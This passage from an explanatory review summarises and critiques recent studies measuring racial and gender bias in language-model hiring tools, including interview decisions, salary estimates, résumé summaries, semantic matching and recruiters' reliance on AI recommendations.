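*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that gives each person the traits of the advantaged group, scores them again, and flags anyone whose outcome changes. Barach tested it on US census records, using high income as a stand-in for advancing to the next hiring stage. The size of the score change identified the flagged people with an AUC of 0.963. The share of a person's score that came from protected traits did worse than guessing (AUC 0.265) because it ignores how close the person is to the cut-off. The comparison favors the score change because Barach used the same rescoring to define which outcomes had changed. None of the data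 were résumés.

### Interviews and salaries

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide who should get a phone interview. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 entry-level job advertisements in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no".

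Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white applicant alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443, so the gap was

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

Employers showed a similar preference in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications, where distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points.

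The 13 newer models did not share it. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Among the 12 newer models that the researchers also tested for gender, ten favoured women. These four models show the range:

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | White applicants by 2.12 points | Men by 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women by 5.80 points |
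| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black applicants by 1.04 points | Women by 2.12 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that the later stage of training, which teaches a model how to behave, caused it. The results for the newer models are solid, but the experiment included only one older model. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers change many things between versions.

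Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous public résumés, covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899.

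The men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. To separate the two influences, the researchers varied the wording and the identity details independently, using 300 résumés and four models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Hiding names would therefore remove only part of the gap, and real applicants choose their own words.

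Predicting what someone will earn also differs from judging what they deserve. Men earn more on average in the United States, so a model that predicted pay accurately might give the man a higher figure. An employer who based an offer on that figure would extend the existing gap to the new employee's pay.

### Why the studies disagree

Other tests also disagree about whether models favour men or women. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three models to rank résumés. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they used 39,814 sets, each with a job description and 80 equally qualified candidates with different social identities. The models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. In a 2025 study by An and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. *Who Gets the Callback?*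 (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and found that most of the open models it tested favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women in interview decisions, while the DeepSeek model in the salary study, which may be a different version, gave men higher estimates. These findings are compatible, because a model can select women for interviews more often and still estimate lower salaries for them.

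The measured gap also depends on whether the model judges applicants one at a time or ranks them. Suppose a model slightly prefers men but rates nearly every applicant as good enough for a phone call. If it answers "yes" or "no" about one person at a time, the man and the woman in almost every pair both get a "yes", and the measured gap is close to zero. If it must rank the two, the man comes first every time. For this reason, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 score invented profiles of freelance software developers individually and also rank them in groups of three. Recruiters usually see a ranked list, so results from one-at-a-time decisions may not reflect what happens on a platform.

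Realistic details can also change the result. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added context such as the employer's name and a description of its culture. With that context, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer's real prompt contains such details, so a model that shows no disparity with a bare prompt may still show one in use.

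The choice of comparison also affects what a test can find. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name as a control. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either name. An auditor who compared only the man with the woman could have missed both effects.

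The direction of bias in one study is therefore a poor predictor of its direction in another product. Each hiring tool needs its own test, using the prompt, model version and type of decision that the employer will use.

### Gaps that cancel out

A model can treat groups evenly on average and still treat individuals differently because of their names. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap in the interview study, at three percentage points. But it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The answers favoured the Black applicant in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white applicant in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some of these differences would probably also occur between two white names, which the study did not compare.

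In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the summaries that models write for recruiters. They created 1,073 résumés, attached names typical of eight combinations of race and gender, and had four models produce nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job. They also ran every request twice with the same name to measure how much the text varied by chance.

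The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the evaluations shifted slightly, mostly in a few extreme cases. When a language model made hiring judgments from the summaries, those shifts made its decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group. An impact ratio could miss this. If ten Black applicants and ten white applicants each lost an interview because their names were changed, the two groups could still get the same number of interviews.

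Recruiters reading a lukewarm evaluation would struggle to notice that the applicant's first name had influenced it, because the models had instructions to refer to applicants neutrally and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name.

### A test of semantic matching

Some matching systems turn the résumé and the job description into embeddings and rank applicants by how close the two are, without asking a model to judge each applicant. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a system of this kind in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*.

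Language models wrote the résumés of 100 candidates without any sign of identity and then made nine altered versions of each. One version, for example, turned every candidate into an older woman with a disability. The system extracted skills, education and other job-related details from each résumé and ranked the candidates for five jobs. Compared with a neutral reference version, the results were:

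| Measure | Range across the nine versions |
|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.0013 to +0.0074 |
| Average move in a list of 100 | 4.3 to 5.3 places |
| Candidates who entered or left the top ten | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Original top ten who stayed there | 84% to 92% |

Yashwant and colleagues conclude that stable scores don't guarantee stable ranks. This is right in principle, but the first two rows exaggerate the contrast. If one candidate gains 0.03 and another loses 0.03, the average change in score is zero, but the average move still counts both changes.

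The design's larger weakness is that the researchers ranked each version only against itself, so the older women with disabilities competed only with one another. If the system had taken 0.2 off each of their scores, their order would have stayed the same, and the last three rows would have shown no problem. In a real search, those women would compete with everyone else and fall far down the list.

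Only the change in score can reveal that kind of disadvantage, and it was slightly positive for all nine versions. The test is mildly reassuring about this one system. It can't isolate the effect of any one trait, because each version changed several at once. A résumé altered to add fluent English, for example, may score higher simply because the job calls for English. The researchers ran the experiment only once and say it needs repeating before anyone relies on the results.

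### Recruiters who follow the model

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people act on biased AI recommendations by having 528 participants choose candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or ones that favoured no race. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one race, participants chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

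This is good evidence that a person at the end of the process does not reliably correct a biased model. But the 90% is a poor estimate of what happens in companies, because the researchers recruited participants online, no real job was at stake, and the figure comes from recommendations that were much more skewed than those in the interview study, where the gaps were a few points.

Working recruiters may also find candidates without AI. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, recruiters can search more than 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters and ignore the candidates an AI system recommends, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). Researchers can therefore compare the gender balance of the candidates recruiters find alone, those the AI suggests, and those the two produce together. A recruiter who relies on Hiring Assistant to avoid opening most profiles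 has fewer chances to notice which candidates are missing.

### Beyond the résumé and the prompt

Laboratory tests give the model a résumé directly. On a platform, a retrieval step first selects candidates, and the language model may evaluate only some of them. Semantic Job Search, for example, saves computation by limiting how many retrieved jobs are evaluated more closely. Even if the model scored jobs equally well for women and men, women could get worse results if the jobs that suited them more often fell outside that limit.

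An assistant can also make mistakes before it scores anyone. Suppose a recruiter's notes ask for "some management experience" and the software turns this into "five years as a manager". If fewer women than men in the field have held that title for five years, the new requirement excludes more women, and a name-swap test of the scoring model would not detect this. Zhao and Wei argue that testers should examine every step in such tools, because a successful final result can hide a fault in an earlier step.

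In laboratory tests, the model usually assesses each applicant with no memory of the previous ones, but Berger told HR Dive that Hiring Assistant "learns from its interactions with the recruiter". If a recruiter happens to approve four engineers who all came from the same mostly male company, the assistant may start to favour people with similar careers. Name swaps would not reveal this, and they could not have revealed the gap that LinkedIn's engineers traced to members' behaviour.

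Real applicants also differ from one another far more than copies of one résumé do. A score change of 0.003 would not affect who makes the top ten if the tenth applicant leads the 11th by 0.02, but it could change the ranking substantially if 30 people are almost tied. Converting a laboratory gap into a number of lost interviews therefore requires the scores of an actual applicant pool, which the employer or platform holds.

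A platform may reorder applicants after the model has scored them. If the model scored every woman slightly too low, LinkedIn's 2018 balancing algorithm would restore most of the women's places near the top of the list. It would not correct for the same error in Black applicants' scores, because it balanced only gender. It is unclear whether LinkedIn applies this kind of balancing to the candidates that Hiring Assistant selects.
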